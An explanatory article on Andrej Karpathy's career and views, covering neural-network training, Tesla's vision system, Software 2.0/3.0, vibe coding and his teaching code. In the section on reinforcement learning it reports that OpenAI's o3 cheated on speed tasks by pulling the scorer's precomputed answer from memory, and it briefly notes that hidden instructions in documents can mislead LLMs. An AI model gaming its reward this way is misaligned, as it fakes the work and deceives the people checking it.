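# Andrej Karpathy: work and public views from OpenAI and Tesla to Eureka Labs and Anthropic

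## Career from Stanford to Anthropic, with the basics of language models

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher, engineer and teacher who has worked since May 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI in 2015, led the computer-vision team behind Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, returned to OpenAI for a year and then founded an education company, Eureka Labs. Many people outside the field know Karpathy for coining "vibe coding" in February 2025, a term for having an AI write software and accepting the code without reading it. AI researchers and engineers argue more about three of Karpathy's positions: that training or prompting a program can replace writing one, that people learn a thing by building it, and that AI agents that can do an employee's work are about a decade away.

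Karpathy announced the move to Anthropic on 19 May 2026 and started the same week on the team that runs pretraining. This is the first and broadest stage in making a large language model (LLM), in which a program learns to predict very large amounts of text. Nick Joseph, another former OpenAI employee, leads the team. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), Karpathy was to help launch a new group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of 'vibe coding,' defects*, treats this as a continuation of autoresearch, a set-up Karpathy had published in March in which a coding agent ran its own training experiments. Roytburg makes this link, not Anthropic, but the two projects closely resemble each other. In the announcement, which Quartz (2026) quotes, Karpathy promised to return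 to education work "in time".

More than six months later, neither Karpathy nor Anthropic seems to have published anything from the group, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sped up pretraining. The nearest evidence is a company-wide estimate from September, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The 26% figure is for August, up from under 1% in February, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this measure along with others, including how well people oversee AI agents and where the computing power goes.

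The outside evaluation group METR got extensive access to Anthropic, and its main finding was that the company now develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. The doubling is therefore METR's judgement from data that readers cannot fully see, so they cannot rework the estimate themselves. The finding also doesn't establish how much pretraining research contributed to the speedup.

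In late July, a change to Karpathy's profile on X set off a rumour that he had resigned. Wallstreetcn's *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职* reported that he denied it and joked that he would write a long post if he really left. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what its makers intend). Wright (2026) adds, in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, that the delay could be extended in January. The delay affects Karpathy's team, though postponing one large training run need not stop research on how to do the next.

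### Stanford: joining pictures to sentences

For his doctorate at Stanford, from 2011 to 2015, Karpathy worked on getting computers to describe a photograph in a sentence. His supervisor was Fei-Fei Li, whose group had built ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of the progress in image recognition in those years. His thesis is titled *Connecting Images and Natural Language*.

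The work used neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and nobody sets these by hand. Training starts from random weights, runs the network on some examples and boils its error down to one number, the loss. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a great many times. The method is called gradient descent. For a single weight w it reads

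w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η the size of the step.

Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li (2015), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, had photographs with sentences that people had written about them, but no record of which words went with which part of the picture. Their first model worked that out. An image network took twenty pieces of each photograph (the nineteen likeliest objects, plus the whole frame) and turned each into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. A text network turned each word of the sentence into a vector of the same length. Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives a single number for how well a word fits a region. Each word kept only its best region, and the score of a photograph with a sentence was the total over the words:

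S = Σₜ maxᵢ (vᵢ · sₜ)

with vᵢ for the regions and sₜ for the words. The loss went up whenever a photograph failed to score its own sentence above other photographs' sentences by a set margin. The easiest way to bring it down is to move the vector for "dog" towards the vectors of regions that contain dogs. So the two networks came to share one space, although nobody had ever drawn a line from the word to the region.

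A second model wrote new captions. It received the image vector once, at the start, and then generated a sentence one word at a time, using each word as input for the next, until it produced an end marker. An LLM writes the same way, but without the image and with a far larger network that has a different internal design. Karpathy and Li acknowledged as weaknesses that the image entered only as one added term at the first step and that the matching and the writing were done by separate models.

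As a graduate student, Karpathy also set, almost single-handedly, the human score that image networks of the time had to beat. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), by Russakovsky and colleagues, he practised the task and then labelled 1,500 test images, with five guesses each from a thousand categories. He got 5.1% of them wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014. A second person, who labelled a smaller sample, got 12% wrong. Headlines in 2015 that announced networks had passed "human level" were based on Karpathy's score.

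Karpathy designed CS231n, Stanford's first course on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and was its primary instructor. Students wrote the layers of a network and the gradient calculations themselves before using a ready-made library. Enrolment grew from 150 in 2015 to 750 in 2017. Some of the credit for that growth goes to the boom in the field and to the colleagues who gave most of the lectures by 2017. The recordings and notes were free online, and far more people learned from them than attended in person.

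### OpenAI, and web agents that came too early

Press reports often call Karpathy a co-founder of OpenAI, but the accurate term is "founding member", which he uses himself. Axios has "co-founder" in the headline and "founding member" in the text. The best evidence is the company's own announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (December 2015), which names Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, and lists Karpathy among the other "founding members". The distinction is blurry, because some people on the same list, including John Schulman, later went by "co-founder".

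Much AI research in 2016 was about playing video games. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had been suspicious of games even then and had wanted agents that did something more like office work. OpenAI's Universe, released in December 2016, was a step in that direction. It let an AI agent operate ordinary software as a person does, by receiving the pixels on a screen and sending back key presses and mouse movements. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) took this to the web in *World of Bits*. They built a hundred miniature web pages, each with a short written instruction, such as to click a certain button or fill in a form. They also had crowdworkers invent tasks on real websites, and saved copies of those sites so that every agent would see the same pages.

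*World of Bits* trained its agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a booking form takes ten correct actions, and an agent acting at random gets each one right one time in a hundred. It will complete the form on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. Until then every attempt receives zero reward, so training can't favor any action over another. Because of this problem, *World of Bits* first trained the agents to imitate human demonstrations. That helped, but the agents still performed much worse than people.

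Karpathy said in the Patel interview that the project came so early that nobody should have been working on it. An agent that presses keys at random to find a reward wastes computing power and learns nothing. People who train such agents now start from an LLM, which has already learned something about what a form is and what "book a flight" means.

Later results mostly support this, but Humphreys and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, reached human-level average scores on an extended set of the miniature pages without a pretrained LLM. They needed 2.4 million human demonstrations. Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Solve Computer Tasks*, then beat earlier methods with an LLM and a handful of demonstrations per task. So the missing piece was a decent starting point. Human demonstrations could provide one for toy pages, but it is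 hard to see how anyone could have collected enough of them for the web at large.

### Tesla, and a second spell at OpenAI

Tesla hired Karpathy as director of AI in June 2017. He was in charge of Autopilot's vision system and reported to Elon Musk. That November he published an essay, "Software 2.0", about programs whose logic comes from training. He left Tesla in July 2022, after a sabbatical of several months.

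Karpathy worked at OpenAI again from February 2023 to February 2024, and little about the work is public. Karpathy has written on a personal website about building a team for "midtraining" and synthetic data. Midtraining follows the main pretraining run and uses smaller, better-chosen data, and synthetic data is training text that models produce. The Information, which broke the news of the departure, described work on an AI assistant, and both accounts may be right. The timing of the departure led to speculation, because it came three months after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman. Karpathy wrote that no event or drama lay behind it, and nothing public contradicts this. In July 2024 Karpathy founded Eureka Labs.

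### How a language model works, by way of two talks

Karpathy's public work that year consisted of two talks: *State of GPT*, given at a Microsoft conference in May 2023, and *Intro to Large Language Models*, a one-hour video from November. Together they cover most of what a newcomer needs to know about language models.

The second talk starts with Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. It consists of two files that fit on a laptop. One holds the model's 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The other is a program that runs the model and needs only about 500 lines of code. The program does simple arithmetic, so the model's knowledge has to be in the weights, and nobody can read it by opening the file.

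A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In training, the right answer is the next token in the document, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. An untrained network that gives all 50,257 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 10.8. If it gives the right token a 50% probability, the loss is about 0.7. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

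Pretraining is this exercise over a large part of the internet. By Karpathy's figures, Llama 2 70B took about ten terabytes of text, 6,000 specialised processors, twelve days and about $2 million. He added that the leading models of 2023 already needed ten times as much or more. Learning to predict words also teaches a model about the world. Karpathy's example is an encyclopaedia article about Ruth Handler, who invented the Barbie doll. A model can't predict the article's words well unless its weights hold some information about who Handler was and when she lived. Karpathy compares the trained model to a zip file of the internet, but warns that the compression is lossy, so the model keeps the gist and loses the detail. Asked to continue a product page, it will produce a book number that has the right length but belongs to no book, because a number of that length usually comes next.

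A pretrained model continues documents, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if it were writing out an exam paper. Fine-tuning corrects this using the same method, next-token prediction by gradient descent, but replaces the internet text with perhaps 100,000 conversations in which people have written good answers. The model takes on the manner of an assistant and keeps the knowledge from pretraining. *State of GPT* puts pretraining at about 99% of the computing work, so fine-tuning requires comparatively little.

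The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared several of the model's answers to the same request, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and the LLM then trained to produce answers that the second network scored highly. Karpathy justifies this indirect method by arguing that judging answers is easier than writing them. Few people can write a good haiku about paper clips on demand, but most can pick the best of five. A drawback is that models trained this way give less varied answers.

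The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and it works from its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, including the user's request, any attached documents and its own words so far. *State of GPT* calls this the model's working memory, and the later talk compares it to a computer's RAM. Pasting in a document usually works better than asking the model to recall it, because facts in the window are available exactly, while facts in the weights are more like something the model read long ago. Because the weights don't change, a lesson from one conversation is gone in the next unless other software saves it and puts it back in the window.

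### The change in the recipe since 2023

The November 2023 talk ends with some open problems, including how LLMs could move beyond imitating humans, which has since become the main focus of the field. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first imitated human experts and then surpassed them by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. LLMs at the time had only the imitation stage. Karpathy explained that language in general has no equivalent of winning, because there is no quick and reliable way to judge whether an answer is good, though a narrow domain might have one.

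The narrow domains turned out to be mathematics and programming. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, from December 2025, Karpathy lists RL with automatically checkable rewards first among the year's changes. In rough outline, the model gets a problem with a known answer and writes, say, 64 attempts, each with its working. A program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts slightly more likely and those of the failed ones slightly less likely. No person grades the attempts or shows the model how to reason. The model picks up habits such as splitting a problem into steps, or going back to try another approach, because attempts with those habits succeed more often.

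Pretraining makes the obstacle that stopped the web agents of 2017 much smaller here. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will get about three of its 64 attempts right, which is enough to learn from. Training can also go on for longer than with human feedback, where a long run eventually finds blind spots in the network that imitates people's preferences. A wrong sum is still marked wrong however long training lasts. According to Karpathy, the labs therefore gave RL much of the computing power they had meant for pretraining, and most of the year's progress came from longer RL runs on models of about the same size. Users could also now get better answers from the same model by giving it time to write out more reasoning first.

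Five months after writing this, Karpathy joined a pretraining team. The move is consistent with what he wrote if RL mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally, because a better pretrained model would have more abilities for RL to strengthen.

Karpathy goes too far in the review when he describes the new rewards as impossible to game as well as objective. METR had already reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3, a model trained in this way, sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When told to make a piece of code run faster, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the answer the program had already computed and returned that, earning the automatic reward without doing the work.

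## Programs that are trained or prompted instead of written

Karpathy had been at Tesla for five months when he published the essay *Software 2.0* in November 2017. In it he described neural networks as a new way of making software, whereas engineers at the time often spoke of them as one tool among many, good for some jobs and not others. In ordinary programming, which he calls Software 1.0, a person writes every instruction. In Software 2.0, a person states a goal, usually as a dataset of examples with the right answers, and picks the rough layout of a network. Gradient descent then finds the weights that make up the program.

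Karpathy likens training to compiling, the step that turns a programmer's code into a file a machine can run. In this comparison, the dataset is the code. So if a network keeps missing cyclists at dusk, its makers add labelled pictures of cyclists at dusk and train it again instead of editing the weights.

All this depends on the empirical claim that, for a large share of real problems, collecting examples is much easier than writing down the rules. Nobody has managed to write rules that find a bicycle in any photograph, whatever the light and angle, but almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains one. The problems Karpathy himself cited included speech recognition, translation and Go. He expected trained programs to spread wherever a program was easy to test repeatedly but hard to design.

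Karpathy thinks the most important benefit is that in such areas the network works better than anything a person could write. The other benefits are practical. A typical network of 2017 consisted almost entirely of two operations, multiplying matrices and replacing negative numbers with zero, so engineers could build chips for it and move it easily from one machine to another. If it ran too slowly, they could remove half of its channels, retrain it and get a version that was twice as fast and a bit worse. They could also combine two separately trained networks and train them further as one. Karpathy also lists constant running time, with no risk of an endless loop. This applies less well to current systems. One pass through an LLM still takes a roughly predictable amount of arithmetic, but a model that reasons in writing makes a pass for every token, and an agent can get stuck in a loop like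 any other program.

He says less about the drawbacks. Even when a large network works, people can hardly tell how, so they may have to choose between a model they understand that is right 90% of the time and one they don't that is right 99% of the time. A network can fail silently, for instance by absorbing a bias from millions of examples that nobody has looked through. People can also cause errors with adversarial examples, which are inputs they have altered, often too slightly for a person to notice. Karpathy offers no remedies in the essay.

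### Tesla's vision system

Tesla tested the idea on a large scale. Its cars carry eight cameras, and the software has to work out from their images where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights are, how far away each other vehicle is, and how fast it is moving. Karpathy explained the system in 2021 at the computer-vision conference CVPR and again at Tesla's AI Day. pharath's *Tesla AI day 2021* contains a transcript of the second talk, in which Karpathy went through the design roughly in the order his team had arrived at it.

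At first the network handled one image at a time. A large shared network turned each image into features, numbers that represent things like edges and shapes. Smaller networks, called heads, each used these features for one task, such as finding cars or predicting lanes. Sharing reduces the amount of computation in the car because the large network runs only once for all the tasks. It also lets engineers retrain one head without retesting the others.

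This was good enough for keeping to a lane on a motorway, but not for Smart Summon, a feature that has the car drive itself across a car park to its owner. The kerbs the network found looked right in each picture, but the car needed them on a map of the ground, where a small error in the picture becomes a large one. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, placing a kerb 50 metres ahead one pixel too high shifts it by more than a metre on the map. Vehicles close to the car were also a problem, because one could span the views of five cameras, none of which captured all of it.

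The engineers had written C++ code to stitch the kerbs from different cameras together, and they found it extremely hard to tune by hand. They replaced it with a network that takes in all eight images and outputs one map, seen from above. For each point on the map, this network makes a vector q, the query, from the point's position. Each patch i of each image supplies a key kᵢ, which encodes where the patch is and what it contains, and a value vᵢ, which holds its features. The point then receives a weighted average of the values, in the basic form

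m = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The product q · kᵢ is the same multiply-and-add that matched words to image regions in Karpathy's doctoral work. Patches whose keys match the query get most of the weight. Nobody specifies which parts of the pictures matter for each point. Training can shift the weight to other patches if a lorry blocks the obvious one or the road slopes. LLMs use the same mechanism, called attention, to relate the words of a text to each other.

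The last step was to add memory, because a single moment doesn't show whether a car is parked or only waiting. The system keeps two stores of recent features. It adds to one every few hundredths of a second and to the other each time the car has moved forward a set distance. The second store is for red lights, where the first would lose the arrows painted on the road 50 metres back while the car waited.

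Karpathy (2025), in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, recalled that as the neural networks grew, his team at Tesla could delete a lot of the C++ because the networks had been trained to do the same work. This is the best evidence from his own work for the 2017 essay, but in 2021 the change applied much less to planning than to perception. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the planning software, explained at AI Day that the car chose its path with an engineer-designed search through thousands of possible manoeuvres. A trained network to guide the search was still in development.

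### The data loop

In Software 2.0, most of the work goes into the dataset, and Tesla could collect one from its customers' cars. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes the process, based on the CVPR talk. The team trained a first network and deployed it in "shadow mode", running in customers' cars without controlling them. Small programs called triggers checked for signs of trouble, such as a disagreement between the camera and the radar, or for situations the team knew to be hard, such as tunnel entrances. The team corrected the errors this revealed, added examples to the dataset where necessary, retrained the network and deployed it again. It went through this cycle seven times.

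People wrote the triggers by hand, 221 of them according to Dynamically Typed. When asked whether software could come up with them instead, Karpathy doubted it, because a person has to guess what might go wrong. So the trained program still relied on a good deal of human foresight, which people now used to choose examples instead of to write driving code.

Labelling is easier after the drive than in the car, because the software has the whole clip and can use what happened later. If a car disappears into a cloud of dust and comes out on the other side, the software can work out where it was in between. It can also use networks too large to run in the car, and people can clean up the result. The dataset came to a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of driving, and took up 1.5 petabytes. It had six billion labelled objects, about 6,000 per clip, presumably because the same car gets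 a new label in frame after frame. Even Tesla's in-house staff of more than a thousand labellers couldn't have drawn all of these labels by hand.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Most companies that develop self-driving cars, including Alphabet's Waymo, add radar and lidar to their cameras. Lidar measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses. Tesla built its system without lidar, and in 2021 began shipping cars without radar as well.

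Karpathy's argument against radar was that the cameras had become about a hundred times better, so the radar mostly contributed noise. Adding a much noisier sensor helps little, and it can do harm if the software weights it badly. For example, if two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors, and the radar's error variance is 100 times the camera's, weighting them perfectly lowers the variance by only 1% compared with using the camera alone. Weighting them equally raises it to about 25 times the camera's alone. Tesla's reason rested on its own measurements, but Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, found it sensible, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

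The weak point is that the ratio varies. Cameras depend on available light, while radar and lidar send out their own signals, so in glare or darkness a sensor that is usually useless may be the only good one. These cases are the main argument for redundancy, and an average over a million clips can hide them.

Karpathy made several arguments against lidar. At a Tesla event in 2019 he pointed out that people drive without lasers and that roads and signs suit eyes, and he called lidar "a crutch" that gives a false sense of progress, Miller reports in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. In 2021 he stressed scale. Companies using lidar first mapped every street in detail and then had to keep the maps current, whereas a system that works from video alone could in principle drive anywhere. This is a good argument against detailed maps, but it is weaker against the sensor, since lidar measures the distance to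 an obstacle whether or not anyone has mapped the street. Cost and complexity do count against the sensor. Miller puts the sensors and computers on a Waymo car in 2019 at perhaps more than $100,000, compared with about $2,000 for Tesla's approach, and omitting lidar avoids the work of buying, installing and repairing it. Cheaper cars also allow a company to have more of them on the road collecting data.

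Miller favours redundancy, partly because of two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into white lorry trailers against a bright sky. But Tesla's cars had radar until 2021, so these crashes are weak evidence about cameras alone. If anything, they show that a second sensor doesn't help when the software fails to use it. A US safety investigation that began in October 2024 is more relevant. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened it after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, to find out whether the driving software can cope with poor visibility. It covers about 2.4 million Teslas. A year later the agency opened another investigation, into Teslas that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes, which look more like mistakes in judgement than failures to see.

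Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring from inside each car, and gave its first rides there without one in January 2026. Elon Musk had predicted in 2019 that more than a million Teslas would be ready for full self-driving by the middle of 2020. Waymo is much further along, with more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis of those miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

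The companies with more sensors got to large-scale driverless service first, and Karpathy's general vision system has yet to show that it can drive anywhere without supervision. This doesn't prove that lidar made the difference. Waymo's figure compares its cars with human drivers, not with Teslas. Waymo also uses detailed maps, limits where its cars go and has staff who can help them remotely, and any of these could account for much of its lead. To isolate the effect of lidar, someone would have to run one company's software on the same streets with and without lidar, retraining the software for each case.

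Software 2.0 itself isn't at stake in this dispute. Waymo relies on trained networks as well.

### Prompts as programs

In the June 2025 talk, Karpathy added a third kind of software. A network like Tesla's does the jobs its makers trained it for, but an LLM will do a new job if someone describes it. Suppose a company wants to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. In Software 1.0, a programmer writes rules about words such as "great" and "refund". In Software 2.0, the company collects thousands of labelled reviews and trains a network on them. In Software 3.0, someone writes a request to an LLM in English, perhaps with a few examples, and Karpathy regards that request as the program. He doesn't think one kind makes the others obsolete, and he advised his audience, mostly students, to be fluent in all three.

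A prompt is quick to write and easy to change, but it is less precise than written code. An LLM can solve a hard problem and then make a mistake that no person would, and instructions hidden in a document may mislead it. Karpathy therefore recommended products with an "autonomy slider", a control over how much of a task the user hands over. His example was Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. At the lowest setting, it completes the line the user is typing. Higher settings let it rewrite a selected passage or a whole file, and the highest lets an agent change anything in the project. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, notes a similar range in the search service Perplexity, from a quick search to a long research report.

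The right setting depends on how fast a person can check the result. A model can produce a thousand lines of code in moments, but someone still has to check them for bugs and security holes, so Karpathy asked for small changes and looked at each one. He also wanted screens that show additions in green and deletions in red, because people take these in faster than a written description.

### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

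Karpathy had already tried the high-autonomy end of the slider for fun. In a February 2025 post on X, he described "vibe coding", in which you "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud, accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back in without comment. If a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

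Within weeks, people were using "vibe coding" for any code that an AI had helped to write. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025). He liked vibe coding for small personal tools, but argued that if a developer has reviewed and tested the code and can explain it to someone else, that is ordinary software development, even if an AI wrote it. He thought the wider meaning would give newcomers a false idea of what careful work with AI involves. Karpathy replied, according to Willison, that he rarely vibe coded in the full sense, and usually still looked at the code and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

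Willison lost the argument over what "vibe coding" means. By May 2025 two forthcoming books used the term in their titles to mean AI-assisted programming in general, and one had "production-grade software" in its subtitle. In February 2026 Karpathy proposed a separate name for the professional version, "agentic engineering", in a post that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reprints. In agentic engineering, the engineer directs agents that write nearly all the code, but accepts no loss of quality. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, welcomed the term because engineers can use it in front of a manager, and listed what the practice requires: a written plan first, a review of every change, and thorough tests.

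Karpathy uses MenuGen to show why the supervision matters. He vibe coded the app, which turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Users logged in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe. Karpathy (2026) explains in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that the agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay and get nothing. The code runs, and a test with a single address would pass, so finding the mistake takes someone who thinks about how people use email.

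### What gets automated first

A network can only learn what its training rewards. In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy uses this to predict which work AI will take over soonest. Older software automated tasks that people could specify exactly, such as bookkeeping, while trained software automates tasks that a computer can check. For this to work, he writes, a model must be able to start the task afresh, attempt it a great many times, and have each attempt scored automatically.

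Speeding up a piece of code meets all three conditions. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of Karpathy's autoresearch to have an agent speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. If a change fails, the agent goes back to the previous version. Each attempt uses few resources and is scored automatically, with 974 tests to check that the software still works and a benchmark to measure its speed. Willison reports that after about 120 experiments Liquid ran 53% faster on the benchmark, although hundreds of people had worked on the code over 20 years. Lütke used a model that was already trained, but the same conditions also allow a lab to train a model on such tasks.

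A model can't practise deciding whether a company should open a branch in Brazil. Nobody can reset the market and try again, one attempt takes years, and if the branch fails, the cause may be the exchange rate or a bad manager. The model can still imitate what consultants have written about such decisions, or apply what it learned from other tasks.

The rule explains a lot, but by April 2026 Karpathy had found a gap in it. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car, leading models sometimes recommended walking. A computer could easily score the answer, so under the rule models should reliably get it right. Karpathy explains the failure by saying that labs also have to care enough about a kind of task to train on it. That makes the rule harder to test, because outsiders don't know what the labs train on, and almost any failure can be explained afterwards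 by saying the labs didn't train on that kind of task.

### Trusting a program that nobody has read

Tesla's engineers couldn't read their network either. They trusted it as far as it did well in shadow mode, on the situations they had thought to look for. People can read code from an LLM, but they may not. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer checks every line, even in software that other people depend on. He compares this to using another team's service at a large company and looking inside only if it breaks. But he notes that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. Each time unread code turns out fine, he also becomes a little more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't.

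Vibe coding at the wrong moment can do more harm if the faults in the code are hard to notice. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 200 feature requests from real open-source projects and checked whether the resulting code worked and was secure. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 61% of cases, but code that was also secure in only 10.5%. Adding hints about the likely weakness to the requests did not solve the problem.

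Those figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. The tasks were also unusually hard in one respect, because Zhao and colleagues chose requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. So the result doesn't show that agents are less careful than people, and 10.5% isn't an estimate for everyday software. The gap between the two numbers should still worry vibe coders, because about five in six of the working solutions had a security hole, and someone who only tried out the feature would have accepted them all. Automatic security tests could catch some of these holes and, by Karpathy's rule, could also train models to avoid them, but only for weaknesses that someone has thought to test for.

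## Teaching by building: open-source code, courses and Eureka Labs

Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting code without reading it, but when he wants people to learn something, he tells them to write every line. He bases this on physicist Richard Feynman's saying, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which heads Karpathy's *LLM101n* (2024), the outline of a course on language models. He told Patel that people who have only read about a system easily think they understand it, and that they discover what they had wrong when they try to build it.

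The teacher's job is then to find the smallest version of a system that still works, and to add the rest in an order where each new piece solves a problem the student has just met. Karpathy traces this approach to his physics degree. Physicists start with the term that explains most of what happens and add the corrections later.

Karpathy advises people studying nanochat, his code for training a small chatbot, to put it on the right-hand monitor and write their own version from scratch, looking at his code but not copying and pasting it. He admitted that learners also need to know the order in which the code was written, which the finished version doesn't show, because programmers build a program in chunks rather than from top to bottom. He hoped to add a video about this within days, but a user was still asking for a walkthrough after he published an update in January 2026.

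Karpathy also told Patel's listeners not to bother with blog posts or slides and to build the code instead. Later in the interview he recommended explaining things to other people, because doing so often shows him that he hasn't understood something. The second piece of advice seems right for learners and experts alike, and it means that building is not the only good way to find gaps in what you know.

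The saying also works better as advice than as a definition of understanding. Astronomers understand a good deal about stars, which nobody can build. A student who builds a neural network from scratch knows how it was made, but still can't read its weights to learn why it gives a particular answer.

### micrograd: how a network learns, in 100 lines

Karpathy's *micrograd* (2020) is the smallest of his teaching programs. It does the step in gradient descent that beginners find most mysterious, which is working out how the error would change if each weight changed a little. Take the expression

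L = (a × b + c) × f

with a = 2, b = −3, c = 10 and f = −2. micrograd splits it into single operations and stores each result:

e = a × b = −6

d = e + c = 4

L = d × f = −8

It then works backwards from L. Since L is d times f, raising d slightly changes L by f times as much, so the gradient for d is −2. By the same reasoning, the gradient for f is d, which is 4. An addition passes changes on unaltered, so c and e both get −2 from d. A change in a is multiplied by b on its way to e, and then by −2 on its way to L. Multiplying the rates along the path like this is the chain rule, and it gives the remaining gradients:

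∂L/∂a = −2 × b = 6

∂L/∂b = −2 × a = −4

∂L/∂c = −2

∂L/∂f = 4

We can check the gradients by moving each input by 0.01 times its gradient. This changes a to 2.06, b to −3.04, c to 9.98 and f to −1.96, and raises L from −8 to about −7.29. The rise is about 0.71, compared with the 0.72 calculated from the gradients. They differ because the gradients change as the inputs move, which is why training takes small steps.

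In training, L is the error and should go down, so each weight moves the other way. Subtracting the same amounts instead of adding them lowers L to about −8.73.

Each operation needs only its own rule. Multiplication, for example, passes back to each input the gradient times the other input. If a number feeds into several later operations, micrograd adds up the gradients that come back from them. This is enough to handle a network of any size made of such operations.

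Karpathy told Patel that these 100 lines contain everything needed to understand how neural networks train, and that the rest is efficiency. This is true of the learning rule, but micrograd handles one number at a time, which is too slow to train an LLM. It also doesn't cover what data to use or how to lay out the network. Karpathy's later projects address much of this.

### From a list of names to a chatbot

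"Neural Networks: Zero to Hero" is a series of free video lectures that Karpathy began in 2022. *A scalar-valued autograd engine*, dotterrer's account of following the series as a learner, describes a path from calculus to a model like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The first lecture builds micrograd. The second builds a program that makes up names in two ways. It first counts how often each letter follows another in a list of real names and picks letters according to those counts. It then trains a one-layer network by gradient descent to predict the next letter, which lets students see that training arrives at nearly the same probabilities as counting.

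Counting soon becomes impractical as the context gets longer. With 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name, a table of pairs has 27 × 27 = 729 entries, but a table covering the previous ten letters would need more than 200 trillion rows. A network can handle longer contexts because similar ones share weights. The later lectures build from there to attention. Karpathy calls this presenting the pain before the solution. He also thinks a teacher should let students guess the solution before showing it, because they then appreciate why it has the form it does.

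nanoGPT followed, with about 300 lines for the model and another 300 for training. It reproduces the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in about four days on a machine with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. Its description, which benzales quotes in *nanoGPT*, says that it "prioritizes teeth over education", meaning that Karpathy chose speed over clarity where the two conflicted. Teachers used it anyway. The University of Delaware's *Large Language Models Part I*, a handout for a chemical engineering course, has students train it on Shakespeare one character at a time, a task small enough for an ordinary computer.

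Both nanoGPT and most professional code rely on PyTorch, a library that works out the gradients automatically. In *llm.c* (2024), Karpathy instead wrote the training code in plain C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. The version for ordinary processors is about 1,000 lines in one file. As of one 2024 update, the version for Nvidia chips ran about 7% faster than PyTorch. Learners benefit mainly from being able to read every gradient calculation. However, C is harder to write, and even a small change to the network requires working out new gradients by hand.

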